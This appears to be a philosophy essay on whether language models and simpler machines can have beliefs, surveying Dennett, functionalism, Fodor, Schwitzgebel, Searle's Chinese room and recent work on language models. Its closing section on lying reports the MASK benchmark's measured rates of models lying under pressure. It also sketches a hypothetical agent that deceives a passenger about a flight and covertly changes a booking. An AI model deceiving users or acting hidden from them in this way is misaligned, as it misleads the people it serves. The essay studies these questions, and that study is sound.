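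The agent would pass a strict consistency test, because "Attackers can exploit this function" and "my evidence does not justify believing so" can both be true. It is difficult to show that the agent really holds both beliefs, since a language model might produce the two sentences merely in response to two prompts.

Agolli proposes looking for a double dissociation, a pattern that neuropsychologists use to show that two abilities depend on separate mechanisms. An experimenter would first change the internal signal while leaving the evaluator's warning and record alone. This should change whether the agent keeps its conclusion but not its self-assessment of that conclusion. The experimenter would then leave a strong signal alone and change the evaluator's record, which should change the self-assessment but not whether the agent keeps its conclusion. If both results occurred, each attitude would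 have its own grounds, and the agent would not just be expressing one attitude inconsistently. Each attitude should also function as a belief. The agent should use its conclusion as a premise in further reasoning, and the self-assessment should affect how it reports the conclusion and whether it asks for a check.

But we would expect a double dissociation just as much if there were two believers. If two colleagues disagreed about the library, one could change either's mind without changing the other's. To show that both attitudes belong to one believer, an experimenter would also need evidence that they work together, as Stich's account of belief suggests. The internal signal need not be available to the whole agent, so on Stich's account it is probably subdoxastic. The agent should, however, be able to use both the conclusion and the judgment against it as premises in one decision. Agolli's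 agent does this if it chooses to check exactly those conclusions that it keeps but judges unjustified. If it never did anything that depended on both, it would be simpler to treat the two processes as separate believers with one belief each.

The conflict would then be a disagreement, not akrasia. Agolli points out that the case against the veto would stay the same, since it would still throw away the 57 sound conclusions.

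## Whether passing the tests is enough for belief

Counting the believers in Agolli's agent only makes sense if something that passes the tests really has beliefs. McCarthy and Hayes claimed only that an observer would be entitled to speak of belief. The stronger conclusion needs an argument such as this:

1. To believe something is to be in a state that plays a certain role in what one thinks and does.
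2. The tests for consistency, reasoning, observation and action describe that role.
3. Some machine passes these tests.
4. Therefore, that machine has beliefs.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Philosophers have attacked all three.

### Four theories and one machine

Suppose a language model runs the heating in a block of flats. It reads thermometers, window sensors and messages from tenants, keeps notes in English, and sends commands to the boiler. One belief predicate passes all four tests all winter. When engineers changed single notes and activations, the model's conclusions and commands changed as the predicate implies. Whether this agent has beliefs depends on what role a belief has to play, and the main theories of belief differ on that.

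Daniel Dennett's interpretationism requires the least for belief. Taking the intentional stance towards a thing means working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, then predicting that it will do whatever is rational. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail is a believer. In *Real Patterns* (1991) he answered the worry that this makes belief a mere convenience of the observer. He argued that a pattern in data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every item, even if the description has to allow for errors.

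For example, suppose the heating agent makes 10,000 decisions, about half to heat and half not to, in no obvious order. Listing them takes 10,000 bits. An observer with the sensor records might predict 99 percent of them from the agent's beliefs and goals, and would then need only about 810 bits to record the exceptions, plus the space to write down the beliefs and goals. At 90 percent accuracy, the exceptions would take about 4,700 bits, still a large saving. Dennett accepted that two observers could use different descriptions with different errors, and that there might be no further fact about which one gave the real beliefs.

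Functionalists identify a belief with whatever inner state has the right causes and effects. In 1972 David Lewis proposed drawing these from what everybody knows about belief and desire, such as that people who see rain usually believe it is raining, and that people who believe this and want to stay dry take umbrellas. He replaced the words for mental states in such statements with blanks, and whatever states fill the blanks are the beliefs and desires. Other functionalists would draw the causes and effects from scientific psychology instead. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that this choice matters for language agents, systems that plan with a language model and store their beliefs and plans as sentences. Designers built those sentences to work as beliefs do according to common sense, so they fit Lewis's account almost automatically, but the agents' inner workings may be too unlike a human's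 to satisfy the scientific version.

Jerry Fodor held that thinking uses inner sentences. On his view, the belief that the boiler heats the flat has parts standing for the boiler, the flat and heating, and the same parts recur in other thoughts. This explains why anyone who can think that Ann loves Bob can also think that Bob loves Ann. The heating agent's notes are sentences, but that doesn't show that it meets Fodor's requirement, which applies to the inner states that drive its decisions. The four tests don't mention such parts, though Evans's example of the two speakers suggested a similar requirement.

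According to Eric Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism, to believe something is to fit a certain profile of tendencies. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so, to go there when they want one, to infer that they can put off going to the shop, and to feel surprised if there is none. People often fit only part of such a profile, and Schwitzgebel thinks that in these cases there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether they have the belief. *AI Wellbeing* questions whether feelings belong in the profile, since it finds no argument that including them explains anything better.

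| Theory | Does the heating agent believe that the room is cold? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism | Yes. | Its behaviour stops being predictable from its beliefs and goals. |
| Functionalism based on common sense | Yes. | Engineers find that the supposed beliefs have the wrong causes or effects. |
| Functionalism based on human psychology | Perhaps not. | Its inner workings turn out to resemble a human's more than expected. |
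| Fodor's inner sentences | Not settled by the tests. | Engineers find, or fail to find, parts that recur across its beliefs. |
| Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism | In part. | Somebody shows that it feels surprise, or that feelings don't matter. |

All of these theories treat a belief's role as important, so they disagree mostly about whether the tests describe enough of that role. John Searle denied that playing a role could ever be enough for belief.

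### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, but he uses the rules to choose which symbols to hand back in response to others. The people outside regard the batches as a story and questions about it, and they find his answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands nothing of the story. He concludes that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding, belief or any other state that is about the world, and that a machine with such states would need "causal powers equal to those of the brain". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that Searle's wider target is functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by their causal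 roles, whether neurons or transistors fill them.

The room would do poorly on the 1969 tests. It can draw conclusions about the story, but it can only observe the paper it receives and act by handing out more paper. It challenges the argument for machine belief only once it is connected to the world. Searle also considered putting the room inside a robot, with a camera supplying some of the incoming symbols and some of the outgoing symbols moving the robot's arms. Such a robot might pass all four tests, even though the person inside still doesn't know what any of the symbols mean.

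The most common reply is that the person is only one part of the machine, much as the bit h is one part of the heating controller, and that the beliefs belong to the whole machine. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that there was no room, and that he still wouldn't understand Chinese. McCarthy compared this to Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde, who share a body. Hyde might know no Chinese while Jekyll spoke it well. In Searle's version, one personality produces the other by following a written specification. An observer would then need one belief predicate to predict what the body says in English and another for what it says in Chinese, and would have no reason to expect the two to match.

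Dennett and others have also complained that the story obscures how much computation would be involved. A network with 70 billion weights does roughly 140 billion arithmetic operations for each token, so a person doing one operation a second by hand would need about 4,400 years to produce one token. Anyone's impression of what would or wouldn't arise from such a process is hard to trust.

These replies show that the person's ignorance of Chinese doesn't prove that the whole system lacks understanding, but they don't show that the system understands. People who already think that belief is a role will see no threat to their view in Searle's story, while others will find the replies irrelevant.

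### How cheap a belief can be

Searle also objected to McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs. The study of the mind, he wrote, starts from facts such as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that gives a thermostat beliefs must be false. He argued that nothing in a thermostat can be strong or weak, cautious or dogmatic, as real beliefs can. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), Searle called McCarthy's remark his "all-time favourite" among exaggerated claims for computers, and said he admired McCarthy's courage.

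McCarthy answered that he had only ever ascribed beliefs to machines where doing so was useful, not to all machinery, including telephones and light switches. For example, if you tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is hot, the child quickly learns something true and useful about thermostats.

Searle's example is also weaker than it looks, because the thermostat fails the reasoning test. But the heating controller, which has only three bits of memory, passes all four tests if the observer treats its wiring as a rule of inference. Anyone who finds it absurd to attribute beliefs to a thermostat will probably object to attributing them to the controller too.

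One answer is that being a believer comes in degrees, which is a separate matter from how confident a believer is. Dennett argued for this in *True Believers* (1981) using the example of a thermostat. An ordinary thermostat's beliefs are barely about temperature, since the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if connected to different equipment. Dennett then adds more ways to detect the cold, including an eye that recognises shivering occupants and an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and more ways to act, such as ordering fuel. With each addition, the device suits fewer other jobs, and it becomes harder to read its states as being about anything except this house and its heating. Dennett thought there was no single moment at which it changed from a simple thermostat into something that really represents the world.

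This reply makes Searle's complaint much less damaging, but it also weakens the argument somewhat. If both the heating controller and its owner have beliefs, then we learn very little about a machine from being told that it has beliefs. We would learn more from knowing how many kinds of fact the machine can respond to and how freely it can combine them. Searle wouldn't accept the reply anyway, because he thinks that the thermostat has no understanding and that more wiring of the same kind adds none.

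### Whether the states answer to truth

Another objection is that, even if belief is a role, the four tests don't describe that role, because they cover what a state does but leave out what it is supposed to do. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) develops this objection for language models.

They first reject an easy argument that models have beliefs. The argument is that models seem to know that Paris is the capital of France, and to know something is to believe it. They reply that people can also learn about the world from a dictionary, or about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, and the snow doesn't know anything.

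Hofweber and colleagues then grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's inner states represent the world. But not every representation is a belief, because beliefs have to meet a standard of truth and some representations don't. Someone who isn't head chef at a French restaurant can imagine being one without making a mistake. If they believe it, their belief is defective simply because it is false, even if it makes them more confident in the kitchen.

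The inner states of a network trained only to predict text have a different standard, which is whether they help it assign the right probabilities to the next token. If most writers repeat the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains, a state that leads the network to predict the myth meets that standard. The standard is the same even if the network builds a detailed model of the world, because a simpler, false model that predicted the text better would serve its purpose better.

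The objection also affects the consistency test. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, so something has gone wrong if their beliefs contradict each other. A network that only predicts text learns from writers who contradict each other all the time, and Hofweber and colleagues see no reason to require it to be coherent.

Such a network could still do well on the observation test, since facts reach it through its training text. So the objection is right that the tests have a gap. The heating controller doesn't have this problem, because its designer meant bit c to track the cold. Anyone who hoped that a standard of truth would make belief harder to qualify for has to accept that three bits can meet it more easily than a network with billions of weights.

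Hofweber and colleagues don't conclude that no language model has beliefs. They describe three ways in which a model's states could acquire truth as a standard:

- Developers can train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, and the raters can reward truthfulness.
- A camera or other sensor can make its states depend on what is in front of it.
- Developers can select the original training text for being true, as long as they do so on purpose. Text that merely happens to be mostly true isn't enough.

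Ratings may reward a model only for saying what the raters believe. Developers now also train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers are checked by a program, which avoids this difficulty in those subjects.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that even ordinary training text can supply the aim. Most of the millions of people who wrote it were trying to say something true, which made the text largely true. Training then strengthens the network settings that predict this text well and weakens the others, much as natural selection gave hearts the function of pumping blood. But the text also includes novels, advertisements and propaganda, and training rewards correctly predicting a liar's next word as much as an honest witness's. Hofweber and colleagues seem to be right about networks trained only on text. This matters less for the models people use, since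 their developers have nearly always trained them further.

### The dispute over language models

The third premise requires that a language model pass the tests, and whether any does depends partly on what one accepts as evidence. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace the wider dispute to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

Cappelen and Dever start from the claim that when you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. On their view, anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows about it, and anything that knows something believes it. Answering is also an action, actions need intentions, and intentions need goals. They conclude that ChatGPT has a complete mind, "on par with humans". They treat answering questions as strong evidence of belief, not as what belief consists in,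 so they think the Chinese room doesn't undermine their argument. In the same way, the mere possibility that a man holding a knife over a corpse is innocent is no reason to stop suspecting him.

Cappelen and Dever also defend the reliability of observers, which they put at well over 99 percent. People almost never mistake a refrigerator for something with a mind, or the reverse. Even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, did not fool anyone for long. The model's mistakes are only weak evidence against the conclusion, because children also make things up and give irrelevant answers.

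The knife is good evidence only because innocent people rarely stand over corpses with one. The same sight on a stage would be very weak evidence. Developers train language models to continue human text, so we should expect human-sounding answers whether or not the models have beliefs. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) also accepts that people's judgments about chatbots reflect a tendency to treat them as human. Cappelen and Dever have a fair answer to part of this objection, which is that the model's correct answers are real, unlike an actor's killings, and need an explanation.

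Knowledge could explain why a network passes the tests, but so could a long list of memorised answers. Interventions helped to distinguish the two in Zhang and colleagues' network. Cappelen and Dever hold that finding a representation inside a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for a mental state. They point out that if neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever somebody thought about Aristotle, that wouldn't show that the person was thinking about Argentina. This is a good argument against trusting the labels researchers give to activations. It works less well against experiments such as the one in which replacing the activations labelled Texas with those labelled California changed the model's answer to Sacramento, because the labels correctly predicted the change.

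Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, instead start from existing theories and look inside the model. They ask whether its inner states carry information about the world, cause its output, take part in recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a selection process. They find good evidence for all five. For instance, the Othello network learned from games that used only three of the four possible opening moves, but it played just as well in games that began with the fourth, which it could not have memorised.

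Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether models have beliefs, because beliefs also need stable dispositions to act. People sometimes cite them as defenders of belief in language models, which overstates their conclusion. A small change in a prompt's wording can make a model behave quite differently, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider this potentially the most serious threat to the case for belief. They offer two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, which would make the instance the believer. Or there might be one agent with a constant goal, such as pleasing the user, which says different things to different people. Its contradictions would then be evidence of lying, which requires beliefs.

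In the 2026 version, Goldstein and Levinstein add evidence from coding agents, which divide a task into parts, edit files, run tests and revise their plans when something fails. The agent's beliefs about the code would naturally explain this behavior. They still hesitate, because a user sets the agent's goals, each session starts afresh, and training may have left a patchwork of habits instead of a coherent set of desires. The third reason is the strongest, because employees also take their goals from other people, and somebody with severe amnesia can still believe that it is raining.

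Murray Shanahan is a leading critic of taking talk about models' minds literally. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) distinguish the simulator, which is the model and the software that draws its tokens, from the characters it produces. They argue that what looks like a belief belongs to a character, and that no actor with its own opinions lies underneath, since a chatbot is "role-play all the way down". In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) apply this view to deception, which they suggest researchers can understand as a sophisticated simulation instead of a true cognitive state. They want explanations that refer to the training data, later training and the particular context. They find mental words useful and don't want to ban them, but they think researchers rely on them too heavily.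 By their measure, 48 percent of abstracts about language models in December 2024 had at least one sentence that described a system as if it were a person.

The role-play view explains well why a model's opinions can change with a single instruction. How playing a believer differs from being one is less clear when the model never stops playing. Unlike an actor playing a doctor, who can't cure anyone, a model playing a heating engineer can heat a building. Shanahan and colleagues concede that once a character can send emails or use other tools, the distinction between playing an agent and being one starts to look "a little moot". Sturgeon and colleagues also found that models playing historical figures mostly kept their own representations of what is true, which is some evidence that something in a model persists whichever character it plays.

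### What counts as a lie

Whether passing the tests is enough for belief affects whether a machine that passes them can lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from what one believes, with the intent that somebody accept it as true. Suppose a passenger asks a language model working as a travel agent about a flight that is late.

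| What the model believes | What it tells the passenger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The flight is late. | The flight is late. | Honest and accurate |
| The flight is late. | The flight is on time. | A lie |
| The flight is on time. | The flight is on time. | An honest mistake |
| The flight is on time. | The flight is late. | A lie that happens to be true |

Without the first column, we could check only whether the statements are true, so we could not tell the honest mistake from the lie in the second row.

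Ren and colleagues filled in that column by questioning the models. They wrote 1,500 scenarios that put a model under pressure to say something false, for example in a press statement. They also asked the model about the same fact three times in a neutral way, with two more indirect questions if the answer was yes or no. If the neutral answers agreed, they counted them as the model's belief. If not, they counted the model as having no belief on the matter, and therefore as unable to lie about it. They built intent into the scenarios rather than testing for it separately. Among ten leading models of early 2025, the rate of lying ranged from 27 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but no more honest.

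This method assumes that a model has no reason to lie when the question is neutral. Hofweber and colleagues face the same difficulty with their definition of a model's credence in a proposition:

credence = probability of answering yes / (probability of answering yes + probability of answering no)

If a model asked about a claim would say yes in some form with probability 0.6, say no with probability 0.2, and otherwise avoid the question, its credence in the claim is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. This doesn't work for a model that has learned to lie, because the formula would treat the lie as a belief.

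If models have no beliefs, none of them lied in these scenarios. On the role-play view, the press statement and the neutral answer are two performances, neither more sincere than the other. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a narrower problem. People reveal their beliefs through their actions, but a model that only converses produces nothing but text, so it isn't obvious which of two contradictory statements expresses its belief. Smolin and Wilder note that MASK depends on models having beliefs that researchers can elicit, and their own results support that assumption. They add that a sceptic could accept all those results and still deny that the models believe anything.

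The percentages matter on any of these views, because the public is misled either way. But the views suggest different predictions about agents. Suppose the travel agent is under pressure to tell the passenger that the flight is on time, and it can move the passenger's hotel booking to a later check-in without the passenger seeing. If the agent is lying and believes the flight is late, it should move the booking. If the pressure has put it into a role in which the flight is on time, it should leave the booking alone. An experimenter would have to repeat this with many facts and hidden actions. Searle could still refuse to call the state that made the agent move the booking a belief, but he would then need another word for it.
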